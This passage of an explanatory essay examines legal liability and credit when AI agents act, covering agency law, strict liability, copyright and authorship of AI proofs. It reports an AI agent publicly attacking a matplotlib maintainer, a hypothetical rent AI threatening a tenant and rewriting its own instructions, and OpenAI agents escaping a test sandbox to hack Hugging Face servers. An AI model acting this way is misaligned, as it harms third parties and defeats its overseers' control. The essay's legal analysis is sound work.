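It is narrow because it removes a defence without making anybody liable. The person suing still has to prove their case, and defendants can still present evidence about causation or what they could have foreseen. If the software threatened a tenant in California, Maya's employer could not argue that the AI did it alone, but it could still argue that no careful landlord would have expected such a threat. Both arguments can use much the same evidence, because an AI that acts more independently is harder to predict. Courts will have to stop defendants from reviving the abolished defence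 as an argument about foreseeability. They could do so by asking only whether the employer should have expected some harm of this kind, rather than this particular letter.

Under AB 316, defendants can also present evidence of other parties' comparative fault, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. Suppose a tenant loses $10,000 in wages and moving costs, and a jury finds the employer 60% at fault, the developer 30%, and the tenant 10% because he ignored a request to check the figures. The employer's share is then $6,000, the developer's $3,000, and the tenant's $1,000. If the developer has gone bankrupt, California's rules generally let the tenant collect the developer's share of such financial losses from the employer, but not its share of any compensation for distress. These percentages only divide the loss, and don't imply that the employer would have deserved more blame if the developer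 had been more careful.

The law would probably have little effect on the matplotlib case. The operator's explanation that they gave the agent very little guidance would not excuse them in a California court, but someone would first have to identify them and show that the court had jurisdiction. Shambaugh found some clues to the operator's location but did not publish them, to avoid a witch hunt.

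### Treating the AI like an employee

Much of this resembles a problem courts solved long ago for human assistants. Under agency law, a person (the principal) who authorises another (the agent) to act for them is bound by what the agent does within that authority. Employers must also pay for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* argues that nobody can design a complete legal framework for AI agents in advance, so courts should begin with agency law and adapt it case by case.

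Agency law has a useful distinction for assistants who depart from their instructions. In an English case of 1834, a judge distinguished a driver who makes a detour on his master's business from one who goes "on a frolic of his own". The master is liable for an accident on the detour but not on the frolic. MJ Rathbun's operator wanted bugs fixed, and attacking a maintainer didn't fix any. But the operator had also told the agent to reply to comments and blog about its work, and it did both when it attacked the maintainer. The attack therefore looks more like a bad way of doing the job than a frolic. It would be harder to say the same if the agent had emptied someone's bank account.

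*Acting with AI* (2026) identifies five factors that courts already use and that matter for AI agents: control, authorisation, reliance, foreseeability and deviation from the assigned task. In Maya's case 4, all five support attributing the reminders to her, because the AI does what she authorised. In case 5, the AI deviates from its task by making a threat, but the threat serves the purpose she gave it. An employer would usually have to pay if a human rent collector made a similar threat.

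The comparison with a human agent has limits, because a human agent agrees to act for the principal, owes them loyalty and can be sued personally, and none of this is true of software. Under the American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law, computer programs are instruments of the people who use them, not legal agents. On that view, if an employer's software threatens a tenant, the tenant may have to prove that the employer was careless, as he might if the employer's lorry had rolled down a hill and injured him. If the law treated the software as an agent, he would have to show only that it did something that would have been wrongful if an employee had done it.

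Krook also notes that, unlike a human agent, an AI agent has a "third person in the room", the developer. An estate agent who secretly took instructions from someone other than the client would be disloyal, but AI models follow their developer's rules as well as their user's, and people mostly want them to. If the developer's rules caused the harm, it would be strange to hold the user liable as the only principal.

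Ayres and Balkin (2024) warn in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that where liability depends on intention, using AI might make people immune. A person who writes a malicious lie can be liable for the malice, but if software writes the lie, an operator who never read it can deny any malice, and the software has no intentions in the human sense. Ayres and Balkin would judge people who use AI by objective standards, such as whether they took reasonable care to prevent such harms. These standards would also cover people who keep their instructions vague so that they can deny any intent.

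Some people would go further and make the AI itself a legal person. In the summer of 2026, President Milei of Argentina proposed letting AI agents own, manage and bear responsibility for corporations. Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026) reports the historian Yuval Noah Harari's objection that an AI has no money to lose and no body to imprison. Shruti Rajagopalan makes the deeper objection that nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to companies and rivers, have always acted through human officeholders whom a court could find, question, prosecute and replace. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) summarises her article. If an AI had such an officeholder, it is unclear what its own legal status would add, and if it had none, it would be a new kind of legal person that would be much less useful to sue.

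### Paying without being at fault

Under strict liability, a defendant has to pay for certain harms however careful they were. In the earlier example, Maya's employer should expect about six unjustified threats a year. Suppose each costs a tenant £500 in legal advice and lost work, and a £1,000-a-year safeguard would prevent four of them. The safeguard would save tenants £2,000 a year, so an employer that doesn't buy it is probably careless and should pay for the harm it would have prevented. If the employer does buy it, two threats a year still go out, costing tenants £1,000. The tenants bear that loss under a rule based on carelessness, but the employer pays for it under strict liability.

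Strict liability suits AI in some ways. A tenant would not have to prove what went wrong inside a system he can't examine, and the employer would have a reason to ask whether the letters are worth sending. It also fits the idea that whoever benefits from a risk should pay for any harm that results. Krook would apply strict liability in criminal law, to users for risks that are common knowledge and to developers for public harm and systemic risks.

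The objections are strong too. If a clerk and an AI sent identical threats to two tenants, the one threatened by the AI would get compensation automatically, while the other might have to prove carelessness. That difference is hard to justify to the second tenant, and it might lead companies to keep using clerks where AI would make fewer mistakes. Automatic compensation would also be hard on people who give software away. OpenClaw's makers earn little or nothing from a given installation, and they could not easily insure against everything that strangers do with it.

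A narrower rule comes from the old common law on dogs, which made owners strictly liable once they knew that a particular animal was dangerous. Under this rule, MJ Rathbun's operator would not be strictly liable for the attack on Shambaugh unless the operator had already seen signs of trouble, but would be for anything similar the agent did in the next six days. Shambaugh says the agent attacked nobody else, but the operator could not have known that in advance.

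The law on self-driving cars offers a precedent for moving liability towards the maker as systems become more independent. The policy institute interface points out that British law protects the user of a self-driving car from blame for how it drives and holds the company behind the driving system responsible. The institute proposes sorting AI agents by how autonomous they are in a similar way. This approach would work well for products whose buyers can change little. It works less well for OpenClaw, because an operator can rewrite the agent's character, for example by telling it to have strong opinions and never stand down. That operator has a kind of control that a passenger in a driverless taxi lacks, even if the agent then acts without supervision for days.

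The European Union has withdrawn proposed rules meant to make it easier to sue over harm from AI, as AIhub notes. It has instead extended its rules on defective products to cover software. The new rules are due to apply to products sold after 9 December 2026 and don't require proof of carelessness. They would not have helped Shambaugh, because they cover injury, damaged property and lost data but not harm to reputation. They also exempt free software developed outside a business.

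### When one company holds every role

Responsibility is simplest to divide when the same company developed the AI, operated it and benefited from the work. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment meant to isolate them and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. OpenAI replied that it takes the problem seriously, has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and is being singled out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified.

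The state's case relies heavily on the claim that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. The state describes the attack as "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*), and the attorney general called it one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI's reply may be a fair complaint about being the only defendant, but it is a weaker answer on foreseeability, because a company that knows its whole industry has a problem has little reason to be surprised when the problem affects it too.

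California argues that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as its safety. The claim does not require a particular victim to sue. What a defendant knew can decide these cases. In 2017 a California appeal court upheld such a claim against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes, because they had known it was dangerous. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office objects that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

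No court has yet ruled on these allegations. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged conduct. Such an order would apply only to OpenAI, but other companies that test dangerous agents would learn what a court considers adequate care. The order would do less to settle cases like Maya's, where one company trained the model, another built the rent software, her employer chose the settings, and she clicked yes.

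## Who deserves credit when AI did the work or chose the question

Suppose one of the AI's letters does some good. In case 2, Maya tells the AI only to ask for the overdue rent by the end of the month. The AI drafts a letter that offers instalments to the tenant in flat 6 and asks whether anything in the flat needs repair. Maya skims it and sends it. The tenant writes back about the heating, an engineer fixes it, and by spring the tenant has paid off the arrears. Maya's employer gives her a bonus.

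When the same instruction produced a threat about the tenant's reference, she skimmed that letter too, and he could fairly blame her for the threat. She did the same thing in both versions, so if the threat was her fault, she might expect credit for the instalments.

### Blame for carelessness, credit for skill

In *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (2023), Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argue that someone can be to blame for harmful AI output just because they used the AI carelessly, even if they meant no harm. To deserve credit for good output, they must have made an effort, shown some talent or given something up. A student who hands in an essay written by ChatGPT would therefore deserve little praise if it was good, but could deserve full blame if it slandered somebody.

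This result doesn't require a special standard for credit. Maya was inattentive both times, which explains why she missed a threat but not why the AI suggested instalments. Similarly, a driver who reads his phone at the wheel is to blame if he hits someone but earns no praise if he gets home safely. This asymmetry is much older than AI, but AI puts people in this position more often. A considerate, well-written letter used to be fair evidence that the person who signed it had put some effort into it.

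| Case | If the letter helps the tenant | If the letter harms him |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credit for thinking of instalments, less for the wording | Blame for what she asked for or left in |
| 2 | Little credit, because she skimmed | Blame for not reading |
| 3 | Credit for her judgement, if she used any | Blame for clicking yes without thinking |
| 4 | Credit for a good policy | Blame for a careless policy, or for never opening the log |
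| 5 | No credit for the AI's new instruction | Blame if she knowingly let it edit its instructions |

Maya does the least on the day in case 4, but she may deserve more credit there than in case 2 or 3 because she worked out the policy herself. Credit and blame are most unequal in case 5. Suppose the AI had rewritten its instructions to ask about repairs before mentioning money, and arrears had fallen. Maya could take no credit for a rule she had never read, but if the new rule had called for threats, she could be to blame because she accepted that risk when she let the AI rewrite its instructions.

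If she reads every draft and removes three threats a month, she still deserves credit for being careful, as a good editor does. Her employer may never notice, because nobody complains about a letter that was never sent.

Porsdam Mann and colleagues want people who submit articles to disclose whether, how and why they used a language model, and to attach the prompts and the output. They did this themselves because ChatGPT had produced a brainstorming document for their paper. Without such a record, readers can't tell how much of the work to credit to the person.

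### How people share out credit

Some of the same researchers tested part of this idea in 2024 on about 1,800 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore. Participants judged how much credit or blame someone deserved for producing something beneficial or harmful with a standard language model, with a model personalised on that person's earlier writing, or without AI. They generally gave more credit to users of the personalised model than the standard one. The type of model made no significant difference to blame, with a partial exception in China.

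The choice of model therefore affected credit more than blame, as the theory suggests. Participants apparently took into account the effort the person had put into the writing that shaped the model. However, British participants blamed people more for harmful output when they had used either model than when they had used no AI, whereas the theory predicts that using AI leaves blame unchanged. These judgements all concerned imaginary users, so they show how people assign credit and blame but can't settle who deserves them.

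People who give a user less credit don't necessarily give the rest to the AI, so some of the credit for Maya's letter may go to no one. In 2025 Jessica He, Stephanie Houde and Justin Weisz surveyed 155 knowledge workers about writing with a partner. Their answers varied with the kind and amount of work the partner contributed and with who took the initiative, but they consistently gave an AI partner less credit than a human partner for an equivalent contribution.

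### Achievements that nobody can claim

Lee Sedol won 18 world titles at the board game Go, lost 4–1 to the program AlphaGo in 2016, and retired in 2019 because even the top human player could no longer be the best. *Automation, work and the achievement gap* (Danaher and Nyholm, 2020) uses his story to introduce a wider worry about work. An achievement gap opens when machines produce good results that people used to produce, and the people who remain can't claim those results as their own achievements.

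Danaher and Nyholm consider four things when they judge an achievement:

- how valuable the result is
- whether the person played a significant part in causing it, without relying mainly on luck
- what it cost them in effort, time and attention
- whether they acted voluntarily

They weigh the four together. Mozart could write a great opera with little effort, and someone who finishes a marathon at gunpoint has still achieved something. Making a task harder for no reason adds nothing, so Maya wouldn't earn more credit by typing her letters with one finger.

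Workers who keep their jobs can still lose the chance to achieve something through them. Some maintain the machines, and others follow a machine's instructions, like warehouse staff who walk a route an algorithm chose. People who direct machines keep more of the creative work, but even they can't always claim the result as their achievement. AlphaGo's designers built and supervised it, yet its winning moves surprised them, so Danaher and Nyholm don't hold them responsible for those moves in any meaningful sense. In case 3, Maya has a supervisor's authority, but if she clicks yes to every letter, her role is closer to that of the warehouse staff.

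Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, replies that automation can also create achievements. If AI helps a rural doctor diagnose cancer as accurately as a specialist, the doctor can save patients who would otherwise have died. Scripter calls this achievement spread. In an achievement swap, automating one task frees people for another. One economist told Scripter that software now does most of the difficult calculations in statistical research. Economists therefore spend much more time designing statistical models, which is also difficult but more enjoyable.

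Both effects depend on some difficult work remaining. Scripter imagines a technology that lets anyone cure any disease with a touch, and accepts that healing might then stop being an achievement. He also thinks Danaher and Nyholm misdescribe the warehouse. In his view, choosing a route between shelves was never much of an achievement, and the staff have lost a say over their own work, which he calls an autonomy gap. That seems right, and it also fits Maya's third case. She may care less about losing credit for routine reminders than about no longer deciding which tenants need one.

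As Scripter says, whether automation removes more achievements than it creates is a question for evidence. But his reply suggests a general answer to the worry, which is that people can leave calculation to machines and earn credit by choosing problems and judging results.

### When AI chooses the question too

Choosing a problem can be an achievement. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. The question is still named after him, although he never settled it.

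Picking a known problem for an AI to solve is a smaller achievement. OpenAI gave an internal version of its Astra model ten problems. It says that nobody had made progress on the main result of any of them for at least a decade, and that it spent under $2,000 on each. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, points out that OpenAI did not reveal how many other problems it had paid for without getting a solution. That number matters for credit because researchers who tried a hundred problems and announced the ten that worked would have shown much less judgement than if they had tried only those ten.

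If AI also finds the question, it is unclear what the person could take credit for instead. Doctoral students often work on a problem their supervisor suggested, but they still deserve credit for solving it. Someone whose AI picks the problem and finds the proof can't claim credit for either. They may sincerely care about the question and, in Frankfurt's sense, make it their own, but that doesn't earn them credit for the answer, just as football fans don't earn credit for their team's victory by caring about it.

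People can still judge which of the AI's questions are worth pursuing, and some researchers want to protect this role. *No. 031* (Torres, 2026) summarises guidance from a group of geometers that doctoral students and their supervisors must keep authority over which questions matter and check all AI results themselves. *No. 033* (Torres, 2026) reports a similar position from Hoda Heidari and Mohseni, who say that people may delegate a research task to AI only if accountable humans decide which questions matter and the research community can still explain and contest the results. But authority over the questions doesn't earn credit by itself. A student who rejects nine of the AI's questions and can explain why deserves more credit for the choice than one who always takes the first on the list, though both have the same authority.

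Such judgement earns credit according to how much it improves on accepting everything. Suppose the AI proposes 100 payment plans, of which 70 would work. If Maya approves them all, 70 tenants pay, but her judgement has added nothing. If she instead rejects 25 plans, 20 of which would have failed, she prevents about twelve more failures than if she had rejected 25 at random, which would have caught only seven or eight bad plans. She could fairly claim credit for that difference, less something for the five good plans she stopped. In practice, her employer seldom finds out what would have happened to a plan she rejected, so it may be unable to tell whether she is judging well or rejecting too many good plans.

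### Copyright in prompted work

Copyright law deals with a narrower question, because it protects the way someone expresses an idea and leaves the idea free for anyone to use. In January 2025 the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone, with the technology then generally available, don't give a person enough control over the output to make them its author. Its reasoning was roughly this:

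1. An author is the person who turns an idea into fixed expression.
2. A prompt mostly conveys ideas, much like instructions to an artist whom someone has commissioned.
3. The AI system decides how to express them, and the same prompt can produce different results.
4. Repeating or revising a prompt gives the user more results to choose from, but not control over how the system produces them.

The Office illustrated this with a detailed prompt for a picture of a cat in a dressing gown, smoking a pipe and reading a newspaper. The system chose the cat's breed, pose and expression, and added a human hand to hold the paper. A person can still own copyright in their own text or drawing if it remains visible in the output, and in their creative changes to the results or arrangement of them. The Office said its answer could change if future tools give users more control.

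Jason Allen's picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* won a digital art prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. He had entered at least 624 prompts into the image generator Midjourney and then edited the result. The U.S. Copyright Office was willing to consider his edits, but Allen would not give up his claim to the parts Midjourney had generated, and in September 2023 the Office issued its final refusal to register the picture. He sued a year later in a federal court in Colorado, which had not ruled by the start of 2026.

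Entering 624 prompts took time and persistence, so on Danaher and Nyholm's account Allen may well have achieved something. But American copyright law doesn't reward labour as such. In 1991 the Supreme Court refused to protect an ordinary telephone directory, however much work had gone into it, because it lacked originality. A tourist can own copyright in a snapshot that took two seconds. Allen's best argument is therefore that his prompts determined what the picture looks like, and he can't prove that by pointing to how many he entered.

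Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture, listing his own AI system, the Creativity Machine, as the only author. In March 2025 a federal appeal court in Washington ruled that the author must be human. It noted that the Copyright Act ties the length of protection to the author's life and refers to an author's heirs, signature and intentions, none of which make much sense for a machine. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026, so the ruling stands. Thaler argued too late that he himself was the author, so the appeal court did not consider that claim, and its ruling doesn't decide Allen's case.

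Other countries can apply a different standard. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright in a portrait made with an image generator, because it considered the user's choice of prompts and settings his own intellectual contribution.

In the United States, Maya's employer in case 2 probably couldn't stop a rival from copying the AI's wording. Porsdam Mann and colleagues describe a work with too little human input as authorless. But if the letter contained an unlawful threat, the tenant could still sue the employer over it.

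### Who should sign a proof

Mathematicians are having the same argument about more valuable work. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* found that the share was only 4% in April 2026. In August, 6% of new papers credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. By late November, about half of new papers disclosed AI contributions, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026). The article also reports that OpenAI signs papers as a company, Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author, and thousands of mathematicians have signed a declaration that reserves credit for humans.

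OpenAI did this in May with its paper on Erdős's unit-distance problem. When a blogger named the employees who had prompted the model and checked the proof, the company's Sébastien Bubeck objected that the result belonged to all of OpenAI and that nobody should single out the people who worked on the last steps. Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) agrees with him about that paper. His point is reasonable, since hundreds of people may have helped build the model. But readers can't tell from the company's name who understood the proof.

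When OpenAI published its ten results that summer, it took responsibility for the correctness of the proofs and credited the mathematical arguments to its system. In a statement quoted in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, OpenAI argued that claiming human authorship of a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent how it came about. The same reason supports listing Claude as an author, because a reader who sees only human names would think those people had found the proof.

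One of the declaration's authors called it "very clever and extremely political" of OpenAI's staff to accept all the responsibility and none of the credit. This is less modest than it sounds, because OpenAI sells the system that gets the credit.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses, had more than 4,400 signatures by late November. It gives humans exclusive responsibility for correctness and citations, and warns that AI can obscure the collective human labour behind a result. Models learn from published mathematics and often fail to cite the work they use, so a paper that credits only the model may hide the people whose ideas the model combined. The warning has some support. Torres reports that OpenAI's latest papers had incomplete citations and unclear proofs, and that Terence Tao announced a project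 in October for mathematicians to revise them.

The Declaration is less convincing on who should receive the credit instead, and OpenAI's objection is strongest on this point. If nobody can trace an argument to earlier work, crediting the person who ran the model rewards them for something they didn't do.

Most publishers' rules favour the Declaration because nobody can hold an AI morally responsible for its contribution, so it can't be an author. Pennock (2026) defends this reasoning in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*. Scientists who use such agents must supervise them, disclose what they did and answer questions about the work. The Association for Computing Machinery, which publishes leading computer science journals, requires every author to be an identifiable human who made a substantial intellectual contribution and takes full responsibility for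 the content. It doesn't accept a group as an author. Silicon Reckoner concludes that OpenAI will have to name people if it wants to publish there. But if an AI found the whole proof, there may be nobody eligible to name, because the people who can take responsibility for it contributed too little to be authors.

One way to decide who deserves credit is to define an author as whoever can answer for the text. Bjerre (2026) takes this view in *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship*, which discusses a Danish dispute in which the culture minister said that the entrepreneur Martin Thorborg had not written his own autobiography because he had used AI. The definition works fairly well for an autobiography, since only Thorborg can say whether the book is true to his life. It works badly for a proof, because a good teacher can defend every line of a proof of Pythagoras's theorem without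 having discovered it.

Separating the two roles would be clearer. A paper could name the system that found the argument, the people who posed the problem and checked the proof, and at least one person who answers for all of it. Scientists have changed such conventions before. At the SLD, a particle detector at Stanford, rules written in 1988 made every physicist in the collaboration an author of its physics papers and added the engineers to the first one. Silicon Reckoner treats these rules as political decisions, which suggests that mathematicians are free to choose different rules.

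People already accept blame for what AI writes. In August, Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced a proof about the six-dimensional sphere in a nearly 100-page paper written using Claude. Another mathematician complained that the paper was too poorly written to check quickly. Quanta Magazine reports that Alpöge agreed and took the blame for the write-up.

András Juhász, an Oxford mathematician, thinks the main aim should be to enlarge public mathematical knowledge, whether people or AI make the discoveries. His essay *AI and Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) also argues for preserving people's ability to understand mathematics, but not for leaving problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working. On this view, who gets credit matters less, but it still matters because universities use credit to decide whom to hire.

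Students at the California Institute of Technology planned a contest in which teams would use AI to attack open problems. Thousands of people signed a letter against it, partly because they feared that AI companies would take credit for talented students' work. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how the two sides agreed on a contest to find new proofs of old results instead. One of the existing proofs they considered runs to more than 250 pages. The new contest partly answers the question of credit, because a team that found a short, clear proof of a known theorem would deserve credit for it, provided the students had done more than ask an AI for it.
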